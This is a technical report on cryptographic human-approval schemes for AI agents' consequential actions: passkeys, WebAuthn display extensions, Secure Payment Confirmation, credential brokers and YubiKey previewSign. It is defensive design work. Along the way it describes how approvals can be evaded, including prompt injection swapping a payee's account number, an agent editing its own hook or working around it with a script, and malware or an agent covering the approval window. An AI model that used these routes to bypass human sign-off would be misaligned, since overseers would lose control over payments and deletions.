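Berladskyy and Aßmuth demonstrated another route by adding a false certificate authority to the victim's browser and redirecting its traffic. The browser then accepted their copy of a website as the real one. The copy passed on a challenge from the real site, and the victim's passkey signed it. Against a payment gateway, the copy could show the victim one payment and pass on the digest of another. To set this up, the attacker needs malware on the victim's device or physical access to it.

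The company can reduce the risk by giving the approval page its own domain and keeping outside scripts off it. W3C warns that malicious code on a relying party's domain can void all of WebAuthn's guarantees. A separate passkey for approvals also helps. If managers use one passkey for everything, a compromised page on that passkey's domain could present a payment as a routine login, and a security key without a screen can't show them the difference.

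In Besozzi's terminal version, a local program takes the browser's place. Anyone who can alter that program controls both the text in the terminal and the origin in the client data. Thales leaves the display to the bank's app or website. Its extension also lets the bank compute the digest from data other than the displayed text, for instance a whole contract when the screen shows only a reference number. The developer then has to make sure that the displayed text corresponds to that data.

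### Using the passkey on a phone

Signing with a passkey stored on a phone does not by itself show the payment on the phone's screen. When a user on a computer chooses such a passkey, the computer displays a QR code, the user scans it with the phone, and the two devices confirm over Bluetooth that they are close together. The page still runs in the computer's browser, which writes the client data and sends the phone only the domain and a hash of that data.

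The phone can therefore show an account name and `approve.example.com`, but not the supplier or the amount. Even if the browser sent the complete client data, the challenge inside it would be another hash. Standards groups have tried to make WebAuthn display the action, and newer security keys can sign an action's raw bytes, but an ordinary passkey request does neither.

The manager gets an independent view only by opening the approval page on the phone itself. The phone then downloads the text directly from the gateway, and its own browser requests the signature. Malware on the laptop can no longer change what the manager reads.

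The QR code also allows an attack that needs no malware. Berladskyy and Aßmuth describe a fake page that shows the victim a QR code from the attacker's own login attempt. When the victim scans it, the phone signs the challenge for the attacker. The attacker has to be within Bluetooth range, so the risk is greater in an office or café than over the internet.

### Synced passkeys and software authenticators

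A synced passkey weakens the claim that the approval came from separate hardware. Suppose the manager creates a passkey on a phone and the phone's maker copies it to the manager's laptop, where the agent runs. The gateway checks the signature against the same public key whichever device signs, so the check cannot show whether the approval came from the phone. An attacker who takes over the account that syncs the keys might also be able to add their own device.

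The flags show part of this. The authenticator sets the backup-eligibility flag when it creates the key and cannot change it later. If presence and verification are also set, a synced passkey with a current backup returns 00011101 instead of the 00000101 that a device-bound passkey returns. A gateway can restrict approvals to device-bound passkeys by rejecting any key that has the eligibility flag set.

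However, the authenticator sets these flags itself, and it may be ordinary software. The password manager KeePassXC, for example, stores passkeys in an encrypted file on the computer. W3C notes that an authenticator that is part of the browser's own system may deserve no more trust than the browser. The standard also defines virtual authenticators for automated testing. A test program can load a private key into one and make it report user verification when nobody is there.

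Berladskyy and Aßmuth modified a software authenticator so that it generated keys the attacker already knew. The victim registered and logged in normally, while the attacker could sign with the same key from anywhere. Modifying a shared cryptographic library would have the same effect on every program that uses it, although this usually requires administrator rights.

To rule out software keys, the gateway has to require attestation at registration and accept only approved models. Phones have their own forms of attestation, with different limits. W3C says that attestation does not show whose authenticator is replying. An attacker who intercepts the registration could substitute a genuine security key of the same model, so the company also needs a secure registration procedure.

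Device-bound keys are also harder to manage. If the manager loses their only authenticator, the private key is lost with it. W3C recommends registering several authenticators for each account, which in practice means buying and tracking at least two for every approver.

### Services that can demand a signature

All of these checks depend on an enforcement point that the agent cannot bypass. This is simplest to set up when the action happens on a remote service that already supports an outside check. *Human Authorization in Agentic Workflows* (da Silva, 2026) explains how Tempo, a blockchain company, does this for changes to its software. GitHub, which hosts the code, will not merge a change into a protected project until Tempo's approval server reports that a reviewer has confirmed it.

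Each reviewer's Mac holds a signing key in its Secure Enclave, an isolated part of the chip. The key works only after a fingerprint check and becomes invalid if anyone changes the enrolled fingerprints. When a reviewer approves a change on GitHub, Tempo's server sends a request to a program on the reviewer's Mac. The program displays the project, the change and its version, and prompts for a fingerprint. Malware with a stolen GitHub login can submit an approval, but the reviewer then sees an unexpected prompt and can refuse it.

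Tempo uses its own message format rather than WebAuthn. The signed message contains an approval number, the decision, the identity of the key and the time. The server checks that the request is still open and that the message is recent. It allows only one open request per reviewer, so that nobody confuses two prompts. The message contains no digest of the code change, so only the server's records link the signature to the change. The prompt also appears on the reviewer's laptop, where malware might alter it. An agent that controls the laptop still cannot merge code by itself, because GitHub makes that decision outside the laptop.

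### Local commands and credential brokers

A command on the user's own computer has no such independent verifier. For example, a Claude Code hook could require a passkey signature before an agent deletes a project folder, but the hook runs under the same account as the agent. The agent might change the hook's settings, or delete the folder through a script that the hook does not recognise. The operating system lets any program with the user's rights delete the files, without checking for a signature.

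In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) found that attacks on coding agents in 2025 and 2026 exploited safeguards that ran inside the program they were supposed to restrain. In some of these attacks, settings files inside a code project bypassed the agent's trust prompts.

A company can create a verifier by taking away the agent's permission to perform the action itself. The agent could run under a separate account that can't delete the folder, and a small privileged program could delete it after checking the signature. For most files, regular backups that the agent can't reach are probably a better use of effort, since they also cover mistakes that the user approved.

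Many consequential actions need a credential, such as a password for a production database or a token for publishing software. A credential broker, a separate program that holds the credentials and uses them on the agent's behalf, can require a valid approval before each use. Station70's *Credential controls for AI coding agents* describes a commercial broker. The broker lets an agent read and search code without interruption, but requires approval for changes to production systems. It keeps the signing keys for Amazon's cloud in isolated hardware.

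Ganesan proposes a more complete design, though nobody has fully built it. The agent's keys sit in secure hardware under the control of a program that runs outside the agent's account. When the agent requests a high-risk action:

1. The program writes a record that contains the action, the service's domain, the service's challenge and a counter, and signs it with the agent's key.
2. It sends a summary to the approver's own device, where a passkey signs the hash of the record.
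3. The service checks both signatures and the approver's standing limits for the agent.
4. If everything matches, the service issues a short-lived token that works only together with the agent's key.

The service verifies the person's approval, so an attacker who takes over the agent gains little by falsely claiming that the person approved. But this works only if the service supports the scheme. For existing services that don't, Ganesan falls back on a broker that obtains an ordinary token and keeps it away from the model. The service then accepts whatever the broker sends, so the approval is only as reliable as the separation between broker and agent.

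That separation is weakest on a developer's laptop. Ganesan's program accepts requests only from processes that it launched, and some operating systems cannot identify those processes reliably. The design also doesn't defend against attackers with administrator rights, which many developers have on their own machines. Running the broker on another computer avoids both problems but adds a server to secure and keep available.

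The company also has to remove every other copy of the credentials. If the database password remains in a configuration file, the agent can connect directly and bypass the broker. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools. Of these, 88% needed credentials and 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens, while only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access. In the "s1ngularity" attack of 2025, malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Removing the extra copies will probably take most companies longer than adding the passkey.

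Finally, the approval must not allow more than the user agreed to. Besozzi's procedure ends with a new token that carries the necessary privileges. If the agent client could use that token for an hour, it could perform any other action those privileges allow. To limit the approval to one action, the gateway has to withhold the token from the client or accept it only for the call that the user signed.

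### Reaching the user from a terminal

Passkeys normally need a web page, but coding agents often run in a terminal, sometimes on a remote server with no browser. *Securing AI Coding Agents* gives this as the reason for keeping the approval in the terminal. Besozzi's draft limits the method to agents whose client the operator controls, and recommends sending the user to a browser for third-party clients. Claude Code is normally a third-party client, and the prototype uses a hook to get around the restriction.

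The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data, has a procedure for this. Its latest version dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines a form mode, in which the user answers inside the agent client, and a URL mode, in which the user opens a web address. For the payment, URL mode works like this:

1. The agent client calls the payment tool on the gateway, which acts as an MCP server.
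2. The gateway replies that it needs input. It sends the address of the approval page and a piece of state, which is data that identifies the pending request.
3. The client shows the full address and asks the user for permission to open it.
4. The client opens the page in a browser view whose contents neither it nor the model can inspect. It then repeats the tool call with the answer "accept" and the state.
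5. The gateway checks whether a valid passkey signature has arrived. If so, it pays; otherwise it waits or asks again.

"Accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page. A developer who treats it as approval of the payment lets the agent client make the decision, because the client could send "accept" without asking anyone. The November 2025 version let the server notify the client when the user had finished. According to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the July version removed this notice, and the client now finds out by repeating the call. *Elicitation stabilized* (2026) announced a similar URL mode for the Agent Client Protocol in July, which keeps an optional completion notice.

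MCP forbids servers from using form mode for secrets that grant access or authorise transactions. Besozzi's draft appears to conflict with this rule, because one of its examples has the user type a six-digit login code into a form. The code passes through the agent client, which could use it for a different request. A passkey signature over an action digest can pass through the same client with much less risk, because it is valid for only that action.

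The server must also verify who opens the address. The MCP specification describes an attack in which one user starts a request and tricks another into completing it. To prevent this, it requires the same person to do both and prohibits addresses that log in whoever opens them. The rule suits a developer who approves their own agent's actions, but it works less well when an employee's agent requests a payment that the finance manager has to approve. In that case, the gateway would do better to contact the manager directly.

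On a laptop, the approval page normally opens on the machine the agent is using. MCP forbids clients from inspecting the page, but not every client follows the specification, and an agent that can run commands or operate the browser might still read or change the page. Running the agent on a remote server without a browser can be safer in this respect, because the user has to open the address on another device, such as a phone. If the agent substitutes the address of a fake page, the passkey will not sign for the wrong domain.

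## The attempts to make WebAuthn show what is being approved

A security key that signs the 4,800-euro payment receives nothing it could display. The first version of WebAuthn included a remedy, which *FIDO Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (Lindemann and Leddy, 2020) calls transaction confirmation. The relying party sends the user the details of one transaction and collects an answer for that transaction alone. Browser makers never adopted a general version for WebAuthn, although some accepted a narrow one for payments.

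### The extensions of 2019

Level 1 of WebAuthn, which W3C published as a standard in March 2019, included two extensions for showing users what they were approving. An extension is an extra field in a WebAuthn request that browsers and authenticators are free to ignore. With txAuthSimple, the relying party supplied plain text, such as "Pay 4,800 euros to Example Supplies", and the authenticator displayed it before the user approved. The authenticator then signed and returned the text, including any line breaks it had added to fit its screen. txAuthGeneric allowed other kinds of content, with a field specifying how the authenticator should interpret them.

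Browsers did not support either extension, and W3C dropped both from the next version of the standard. Pavol Rusnak (2021), a co-founder of the company that makes Trezor hardware wallets, called this "a great shame". He pointed out that security keys with displays already existed and that the extensions suited them perfectly.

John Bradley of Yubico took the opposite view in a later debate, *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation*. He wrote that nobody had ever deployed these extensions in WebAuthn, apart from a short-lived experiment on Android. This is weaker evidence of low demand than it seems, because a manufacturer gains little from adding a screen if no browser will send text to it, and browser makers see little reason to send text while few keys have screens.

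The 2019 design made this problem worse because only the authenticator could display the text. *Revised txAuthSimple extension* (Lindemann, 2024) noted that this requirement ruled out ordinary security keys in practice.

### Letting the browser show the text

Rolf Lindemann, of the authentication company Nok Nok Labs, submitted a revised extension on 8 February 2024. An authenticator with a screen could still display the text, and if it had no screen, the browser or operating system could display the text in its own window. The idea dates from a 2020 discussion, *WebAuthn and Web Payments*, which also required that the relying party be able to tell which component had displayed the text.

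Lindemann's revision met this condition by recording the text differently depending on what displayed it. The browser always wrote the text into the client data, but the authenticator added it to the authenticator data only if the authenticator itself had displayed it.

The signature covers the text in both cases, but it is weaker evidence that the text was shown when the browser does the displaying. A browser working correctly would show the text in a window outside the web page's control and then record it. Malware posing as the browser could record the same text without showing it, and the authenticator would still sign, because it receives only a hash of the client data.

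When the text is in the authenticator data, the authenticator itself reports having displayed it. If the company required attestation at registration, it knows the device's make and model and can decide whether to trust that report. The notice in which Tim Cappalli (2025) later closed the proposal describes the authenticator as a "known and potentially attested entity", in contrast to an "unknown client".

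The company's gateway would have to enforce the difference by comparing the returned text with the payment it was about to send. For large payments, it could also require the authenticator's record. Without that rule, malware could remove the text from the request and obtain an ordinary signature.

Even plain text raised the question of whether the signature should cover line breaks. Andrew Kozlik (2024) argued that it should cover the exact string on the screen, because a badly placed line break could mislead the user and cause a legal dispute. The relying party would then have to decide whether the returned text was acceptable. It could replace line breaks with spaces in ordinary sentences, but this would leave a space in an account number that a narrow screen had split in two. Lindemann's revision left the line breaks out of the signed text.

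Petr Dvořák, of the banking security company Wultra, suggested a limit of 256 characters, which is ample for the invoice payment but too short for many shell commands.

### Free text in a login window

Bradley's main concern was that users would not understand what they were doing. People know the WebAuthn window as a way to log in, but with the extension it would sometimes sign a statement instead. He expected that explaining the difference would take significant design work. A 2020 bug report, *Current WebAuthn popup dialog text restricts use to sign-in use cases*, had already raised a similar problem. It reported that Safari's wording confused people authorising a payment.

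Free text also lets websites put their own words in a window that users trust. A fraudulent shop could register a passkey for its own domain and later use the browser's window to tell customers to phone a fake bank helpline. Lindemann (2020) considered the security side "under control" but acknowledged this danger, both in the browser and on an authenticator's trusted display.

Dvořák (2025) found it absurd to defend a protocol in which the authenticator signs a challenge that it can't show. He asked why browser makers objected to transaction text in WebAuthn but accepted it in Secure Payment Confirmation, a separate W3C standard for payments. Bradley replied that the payment standard shows a tightly limited set of details and presents them as a financial transaction, whereas the extension would show any text during a login.

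Banks made the most concrete case for the feature. Dvořák (2024) warned that they would struggle to use FIDO2 (WebAuthn plus the protocol that connects browsers to authenticators) and still comply with banking rules. Associations representing about 1,700 German banks issued a joint recommendation, *FIDO2: proposed amendment for the secure display of transaction data*. They wanted the full transaction sent to the authenticator, shown on a secure display and linked to the authentication code. The Swiss Bankers Association, in *Amending FIDO2*, supported them.

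The banks' proposal avoids part of Bradley's objection, because a message on a separate device is easier to distinguish from a login. The proposal still depends on the relying party to supply truthful text.

Bradley was willing to consider a narrower feature for confirming transactions, but first wanted to know why the payment standard was not enough for the German banks. He also pointed to another route, approving a transaction with a digital credential, such as an identity document stored in a phone's wallet app. *Passkey Signing* (Delitz, 2026) reports that Chrome and Safari could request such credentials by September 2026, but very few users had one.

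### Structured text instead of free text

Lindemann also wrote an alternative without free text. The browser and authenticator would receive structured information, so they could tell whether the action was a transfer from account A to account B or the sharing of a patient's health data with a hospital. The browser could then choose its own wording for each type of action, which would give a fraudulent website much less opportunity to mislead the user.

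The drawback is that someone has to define every type of action, and banks alone need many. Dvořák wrote that a typical customer of his company had around 200 types of operation, each with different details. Kozlik preferred plain text because the added complexity could discourage adoption.

AI agents make the problem harder because anyone who publishes a tool for an agent can define new actions, and browser makers could not prepare a form for each one. A general form could list the tool's name and parameters, but the parameters may contain free text. For a shell command, for example, the most important parameter is the text of the command.

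### Why the proposals failed

The W3C working group closed both proposals without adopting them. It closed the free-text version on 2 April 2025, and *Structured confirmation extension* (Miller, 2025) records that the group closed the structured one on 11 June.

Meanwhile, some companies sent transaction details through parts of WebAuthn designed for other purposes. In *Transaction Approval with FIDO2*, the security company Airlock explains that it puts these details in the challenge, as Thales does. This doesn't make the authenticator display them.

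Wultra found a way to show transaction data on the authenticator's screen. A WebAuthn request can list the identifiers of the passkeys that the relying party will accept, and the browser forwards this list to the authenticator. Dvořák described hiding the data in one of these identifiers so that a compatible authenticator can extract and display it. The method works only with separate devices, such as security keys. Bradley warned that long identifiers triggered bugs on Apple devices, that the method probably violated certification rules, and that Chrome and other browsers had blocked similar attempts.

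On 28 October 2025, the FIDO Alliance's FIDO2 working group had Lindemann raise the matter again. His request, *Re-Open "confirmation" discussion*, largely repeated the 2024 design and asked for an official way to send the text instead of such workarounds. The W3C group closed the request on 10 December, and its chair, Anthony Nadalin (2025), gave the reason as "No browser vendor interest to implement".

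That was decisive because W3C cannot force browser makers to add a feature. Nina Satragno (2025) explained in another exchange that a specification needs a browser implementation to become a standard, and that the group removes features no browser implements. Makers of keys with screens can't get around this on the web, because the browser has to pass the text to the key.

WebAuthn Level 3 became a W3C Recommendation (a finished standard) on 25 August 2026 without any of these proposals. It includes an example of a smartphone used as an authenticator with its own display, but the phone shows the user's accounts and the website's origin, not a transaction.

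New features now have to wait for Level 4, which W3C expects to complete in late 2028. W3C's *Proposed Web Authentication Working Group Charter* (2026) requires at least two independent implementations of each feature. Its scope includes signing additional data for uses such as "agentic AI", but it does not mention displaying that data, and it rules out binding requirements for the details of prompts. The scope also includes "dynamic linking of authentication credentials". The charter does not define "dynamic linking", which European payment rules use to mean tying an approval to an amount and payee.

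The proposed signing feature would let an authenticator sign an agent's exact action, but it would not help the finance manager notice a wrong account number before signing. According to Delitz, no stable browser supported the feature in September 2026.

### Secure Payment Confirmation

Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC) is the exception that browser makers accepted. It builds on WebAuthn but adds fields for the payment instrument, currency, amount and payee. cnlab's *Secure Payment Confirmation*, a presentation from a Swiss security company, gives an example in which a customer pays 72.99 Swiss francs to `merchant.ch` and the customer's bank is the relying party:

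1. The browser receives the payment details and a challenge.
2. It displays the payment in its own window.
3. The user confirms with a PIN or biometric.
4. The browser includes the payment details in the client data, and the authenticator signs a hash of that data.
5. The bank verifies the signature and can compare the signed details with the payment it is about to make.

The authenticator still neither receives nor displays the payment details, so SPC provides the same kind of evidence as the browser version of Lindemann's extension, but only for payments.

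Secure Payment Confirmation (SPC) has several advantages over putting transaction details in an ordinary WebAuthn challenge. According to cnlab, users of the challenge method do not know in detail what they are confirming, and an attacker might pass off a payment approval as a login, or the reverse. SPC's separate payment fields make the two easier to tell apart. SPC also lets a merchant's page request an approval that the bank verifies. It can use an additional key tied to one device, which could help a bank that doesn't want to rely on a synced passkey alone.

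Google added SPC to Chrome in 2021, and Edge, which is built on the same engine, also supports it. Safari and Firefox did not support it as of 2025. In December 2025, W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2025) was still discussing a minimum version of SPC and ports to macOS and Windows. A company that adopts SPC therefore needs another method for users whose browsers do not support it, and attackers may try to force the use of that method if it is weaker.

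For the invoice, SPC could show the supplier's name, 4,800 euros and the company account to be charged. But the four fields cnlab lists do not include the recipient's account number. This is a serious gap if prompt injection has made the agent substitute the attacker's account number while keeping the supplier's name. The gateway can include the account number in the challenge so that nobody can change it after approval, but the manager would not see it in the browser's window. The gateway would have to add the number to the payee's name or check it against a list of known suppliers.

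SPC is even less suitable for actions other than payments. It has no field for a database's name or for an agent's request to delete it. A developer could enter the database as the payee and set the amount to zero, but the browser would then present the deletion as a payment.

Banks have the same difficulty with changes to card limits, contact details or the people authorised to use an account. Dvořák pointed out that banks also need approval when a customer registers a new authenticator.

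### What each display protects against

A window that the browser controls protects against a compromised web page. A malicious script can make the page show the supplier's account number in place of the attacker's, but it can't change the text in the browser's window. If the script passes the browser a harmless payment to display, the signed text won't match the payment at the gateway.

The same check works against the fake website built by Berladskyy and Aßmuth, which passed a real site's challenge to the victim's passkey. It also works against browser extensions that can alter pages and requests but not the browser itself. In all these cases, the approver has to read the window and the gateway has to compare the signed text with the action.

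| Attack | Text shown by the web page | Text shown by the browser | Text shown by the authenticator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script or extension changes the page | Not visible | Visible | Visible |
| A fake website requests approval for another payment | Not visible | Visible | Visible |
| Malware alters the browser or covers its window | Not visible | Not visible | Visible |
| The gateway uses the agent's false description | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |

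The table applies only if the signed details include whatever the attacker changed. SPC, for example, would not reveal a different account number under the same payee name.

Protecting against malware that controls the operating system requires a trusted display, because such malware can cover the browser's window with a false one, or replace the browser and write the client data itself. mattimac (2020), a participant in the W3C discussion, named malware with administrator rights as a threat that banks need to stop. Campar explains in *GBIC statement on the secure display of transaction data* that the German banks are similarly worried, particularly about PCs.

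This matters more when an AI agent can run commands on the approver's computer. An agent confined to a web page can't change the browser's window, but one with administrator rights may be able to, and one that can only control the screen might cover it with another window. The manager would then need a separate device that receives the full payment details and displays them before signing.

Neither kind of display can correct a false description, so the gateway still has to build the text from the tool call. For the invoice, that text has to include the account number.

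## YubiKey 5.8 and signatures over the exact action

The failed display proposals would have changed what an approver sees, whereas Yubico has worked on what a security key signs. On 21 July 2026, Yubico (2026) released YubiKey 5.8, a new version of the software inside its security keys. It includes a preview of an extension called previewSign, which lets a key sign the digest of the 4,800-euro payment directly, without the login data that WebAuthn normally adds. Yubico markets the feature partly for AI agents, and its *Beyond the login* suggests requiring a touch before an agent changes the structure of a production database.

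### Raw signatures and a separate key

An ordinary passkey signature wraps the action digest in client data and authenticator data, so only software that understands this format can verify it. With previewSign, the key signs exactly the bytes it receives. According to Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview*, the result is a plain ECDSA P-256 signature, which is a widely used type. Existing software for signed PDFs, emails or access tokens can check it, so the company could give the finance manager's signature to a bank or auditor that does not use WebAuthn.

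A login key could not safely sign any bytes on request, because an attacker could give it 69 bytes laid out like a login, with any domain and flags the attacker chose. previewSign therefore uses a second key pair. Lundberg (2024) proposed the feature to W3C in *Add "sign" extension* and explained that the separate key stops anyone from using the feature to get around a passkey's restriction to one domain.

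The drawback is that the signed bytes no longer include the website's origin or the flags for user presence and user verification.

| | Ordinary passkey signature | previewSign signature |
|---|---|---|
| Signed bytes | Authenticator data and a hash of the client data | Whatever the host sends, usually a digest |
| Software needed to verify | A WebAuthn verifier | Any standard ECDSA library |
| Website's origin | In the client data | Only if the application puts it in the signed text |
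| Touch and PIN | Flags in every signature | A policy set when the key is created |

Yubico's *Class PreviewSignExtension* documents the policy that replaces the flags. When a program asks for a signing key, it specifies whether the key requires user presence and user verification. The YubiKey also returns a separate attestation for the new key, as Yubico's *Class PreviewSignGeneratedKey* explains. A later signature will look the same under any policy, so the company has to establish the policy when it enrols the key. This matters because Lundberg's proposal also covers "possibly unattended" security keys, which would sign with nobody there.

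A gateway can recover some of the missing information if it keeps the YubiKey's whole reply. The raw signature arrives inside authenticator data, which also contains the domain hash and flags. A bank that receives only the payment, the signature and the public key doesn't have the hash or the flags.

The application can write the origin into the payment text, for example by adding `"service":"approve.example.com"`. This prevents another service from accepting the signature, but it is weaker than the origin in an ordinary passkey signature, because a browser records the site it is connected to, while a fake site could copy the correct name into the text. Ganesan's solution for agents could be adapted here. The program that runs the agent takes the origin from the live encrypted connection, so the model can request an action but cannot choose which service the signature names.

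### Four steps and a ticket

For the invoice payment, previewSign would work like this:

1. **Create the key.** The manager touches the YubiKey once. It returns a seed public key and two identifiers, which the company stores.
2. **Derive a public key.** The gateway combines the seed public key with fresh randomness to make a new public key and a ticket. It can repeat this as often as it likes without the YubiKey.
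3. **Sign.** A program on the manager's computer hashes the payment text and sends the digest, the ticket and the identifiers to the YubiKey. When the manager touches it, the YubiKey uses the ticket to compute the matching private key, signs the digest and discards that private key.
4. **Verify.** The gateway checks the signature with the derived public key and confirms that the digest matches the payment it is about to send.

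previewSign does not prevent replay, so the payment text still needs a one-time number and an expiry time, and the gateway has to enforce both.

The second step is unusual because it creates a public key before its private key exists. The method is called Asynchronous Remote Key Generation (ARKG). Frymann and colleagues introduced it in 2020, according to Manulis and Nartz, in *Distributed Asynchronous Remote Key Generation*. The version in the YubiKey relies on a property of elliptic-curve keys. A private key is a secret number *s*, and its public key is *S* = *s*·*G*, where *G* is a fixed point that everyone knows. Multiplying is easy, but nobody can feasibly work back from *S* to *s*. If the gateway adds a random number *t*, it gets a new pair:

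new public key = *S* + *t*·*G*

new private key = *s* + *t*

The new private and public keys match because (*s* + *t*)·*G* equals *S* + *t*·*G*. The gateway has *S* and *t*, so it can compute the new public key, but it cannot compute the private key because it does not have *s*.

The YubiKey needs *t* to sign and gets it from the ticket. The seed public key consists of *S* and a second public key used for sending secrets to the YubiKey. The gateway uses the second key to lock a random secret in the ticket, which only the YubiKey can open, and both sides calculate *t* from that secret. *The Asynchronous Remote Key Generation (ARKG) algorithm* (Lundberg and Bradley, 2026) specifies the procedure and states that even a malicious program on the gateway's side cannot weaken a correct implementation on the YubiKey.

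Outsiders cannot link the derived keys. Any two public keys have some value of *t* that connects them, so an observer who doesn't know *t* learns nothing by comparing them. The gateway can link the keys because it derived them.

This was designed mainly for digital identity wallets, where two shops could otherwise recognise the same customer by a repeated public key. It is less useful for a company's internal approvals, since an auditor wants to know that the same manager signed all of them. The company would have to record which derived keys belong to whom, or derive one key per manager and keep using it.

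Unlinkability also makes it harder to prove that a key is in hardware. A derived public key looks like any other P-256 key, so a bank that sees only this key cannot tell where the private key is. Yubico says verifiers can confirm the hardware origin without tracking the user, but to do this the bank needs a statement from someone who checked the attestation of the original seed, such as a certificate from the company.

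### An altered payment and a fleet of agents

Yubico held an online hackathon for the new firmware on 5 August 2026. According to Yubico's *Code and connections*, several teams used previewSign to require a touch before an agent could transfer money or modify a database. Two projects, ActionSeal and SpendGuard, hashed the payee, amount, action and one-time number in a fixed format. If anyone changed one byte after approval, verification failed.

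That is the right behaviour for the invoice, but an ordinary passkey signature gives the same protection when the gateway uses the action digest as the challenge. With previewSign, others can also verify the signature without the surrounding WebAuthn data. A company whose own gateway is the only verifier gains little from this.

Another project, Sybil-Bounded Swarm, used a single touch to give a fleet of agents authority for a set period. The YubiKey requires a touch for every signature, so that touch presumably approves a general grant that the agents then use for their own actions. The person who touches the key has not seen those actions, most of which don't exist yet.

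Such a grant may be reasonable if it has a spending limit, a list of permitted payees and a short expiry. But its signature is not evidence that a person approved any particular payment, and records should not present it that way. Gervais's *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask for approval* recommends that records distinguish actions someone confirmed at the time from actions covered by an earlier permission. The cryptography can't make this distinction by itself, because signatures over "pay INV-2071" and "pay any invoice this week" are equally valid.

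### The touch in IBM and Auth0's approval process

In March 2026, IBM, Yubico and the identity company Auth0 presented a joint framework for approving agents' actions (IT Brief New Zealand, *Yubico, IBM & Auth0 add human checks to AI actions*, 2026). In an article written with Yubico, Naveen Kaul of IBM Consulting explains that an IBM agent proposes an action and a policy engine decides whether it needs approval. Typical triggers are a transfer above a set amount, a new business partner or the release of production code. Routine actions go ahead automatically.

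For the others, Auth0 contacts the approver through CIBA, a standard for requesting approval on another device. The request includes details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X." For the riskiest actions, the approver must also touch a YubiKey.

Kaul claims the touch proves the approver is physically present, ties the approval to a verified identity, and prevents replay or remote manipulation. A touch alone does not identify the approver, so the key should also require a PIN or fingerprint. With that addition, the YubiKey improves on a tap in an app, because an attacker who has taken over the approver's account still can't sign.

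The claim about manipulation depends on whether the YubiKey signs the amount and vendor or only a login challenge, which the article does not specify. If it signs only a login challenge, the link between the touch and the $500,000 exists only in Auth0's and IBM's systems, and an attacker who could alter the transfer there could do so without invalidating the signature. The partners presented the framework four months before the YubiKey 5.8 firmware became generally available, and previewSign is still a preview, although an ordinary passkey could have signed a digest of the transfer.

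Yubico announced a similar integration with Delinea, a company that manages access to sensitive systems. According to a press release published by Scoop, a person uses a YubiKey to sign a token with a defined scope before an agent's workflow may continue, and Delinea's software enforces the result. Albert Biketi, Yubico's chief product and technology officer, acknowledged in Yubico's marketing material that without such enforcement, hardware attestation is "a signature with no enforcement point". The hackathon projects have the same weakness if the agent has its own copy of the database password.

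### A key without a screen

A YubiKey has no screen to show the manager the payment. In previewSign's usual procedure, the host also hashes the payment and sends the YubiKey the 32-byte hash, from which it cannot recover the payee or amount. The manager's touch therefore authorizes a signature over whatever the host sent.

Malware on the manager's laptop can therefore show one payment and have the key sign another, as it can with an ordinary passkey. Browsers also don't yet support the previewSign extension, so the company has to replace the browser with its own program to show the payment and pass the digest to the key. An agent on the laptop might alter that program too.

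*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about signing hardware in general. Once an agent can request signatures, the hardware cannot distinguish a request the operator wanted from one that came from text planted in an email. In the paper's design, if the operator has committed to a document in advance, the software compares hashes and detects any change. Otherwise, it always asks a person, and security depends on what that person sees.

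Yubico's marketing overstates what the hardware can do. TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, an opinion piece by a Yubico product manager, presents the signature as cryptographic proof of human intent. It also calls push notifications on phones vulnerable to interception. But a phone can show the payment on a separate screen, which a YubiKey cannot do. Gervais argues that a touch, a verified fingerprint and a decision about particular terms are separate facts that need separate evidence. A manager who touched the key for a payment they never saw did not intend to make it. The Bybit theft in 2025 showed how expensive it can be to sign a transaction without a readable account of it.

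The best remedy available with existing hardware is to use the YubiKey with a different device. The manager could open the gateway's approval app on a phone, read the payee, account number and amount there, and hold a wireless model of the YubiKey against the phone to sign. The app should compute the digest from the text it displays, so that malware on the laptop can't control either one. The phone has to be free of malware, but an attacker who steals it or takes over the manager's phone account still can't sign without the YubiKey.

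### Preview status

Yubico warns developers not to use previewSign in production. The extension and its signing algorithm are unfinished, and the algorithm's temporary identification number will change. Yubico's *YubiKey 5.8 Early Access* told testers to expect a migration and recommended PIV, the YubiKey's older smart-card function, for production signatures now. PIV also signs a digest with a key in hardware, so a company that needs a signature its bank can verify can use it without waiting for previewSign.

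Web pages can't use the extension yet either. Delitz notes that developers have to use Yubico's own software kits, which means installing a program on every approver's computer or phone. Lundberg (2025) moved the drafting of the extension from W3C's project to one run by Yubico, intending to bring the changes back once the design was satisfactory. A company that builds on the extension today relies on one manufacturer's version of a future standard.

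The firmware also supports Secure Payment Confirmation, which would let the browser display the amount and payee. But Yubico noted on its early-access page in February 2026 that browsers did not yet support this with separate security keys, so it was still experimental for YubiKey owners.

### Buying, enrolling and losing keys

Owners cannot update a YubiKey's firmware, a restriction meant to prevent attackers from replacing it. A company with older YubiKeys must therefore buy new ones to use previewSign. Some government users don't have that option. According to Yubico's *5.8 Firmware Specifics*, the FIPS series, which is certified to a US government standard for cryptographic hardware, remains on version 5.7.4.

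The hardware is fairly cheap. *Yubico expands OpenAI security key bundle to 10 more countries* (Jadhav, 2026) reports a price of $68 for two keys, one of them a backup. At that price, equipping 20 approvers would cost $1,360. The bundle is for logging in to OpenAI accounts, so its price is only a guide to the cost of approval keys. Enrolment, replacement and support will probably cost a company more than the keys.

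At enrolment, the company must check that the new key is the one it gave the manager. Ordinary attestation can't show this because it identifies only the model. Enterprise attestation reveals the serial number to services the company has chosen in advance, so the company can compare it with its list of issued keys. Biometric Update's *YubiKey 5.8 brings hardware-backed authorization to passkeys* notes that both the service and the user's platform must support the feature. Version 5.8 raises the number of services per key from two to 16, which makes it practical to register one YubiKey with separate test and production gateways.

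A manager who loses the YubiKey loses every private key derived from its seed, so each approver needs a spare. With ordinary passkeys, the manager has to register the spare separately with every service, so it must stay within reach. With ARKG, the company takes the spare's seed public key once and puts the spare in a safe. Whenever the manager enrols with a new service, software derives a public key for the spare and stores it with a ticket. If the main key is lost, the spare can use the ticket to sign.

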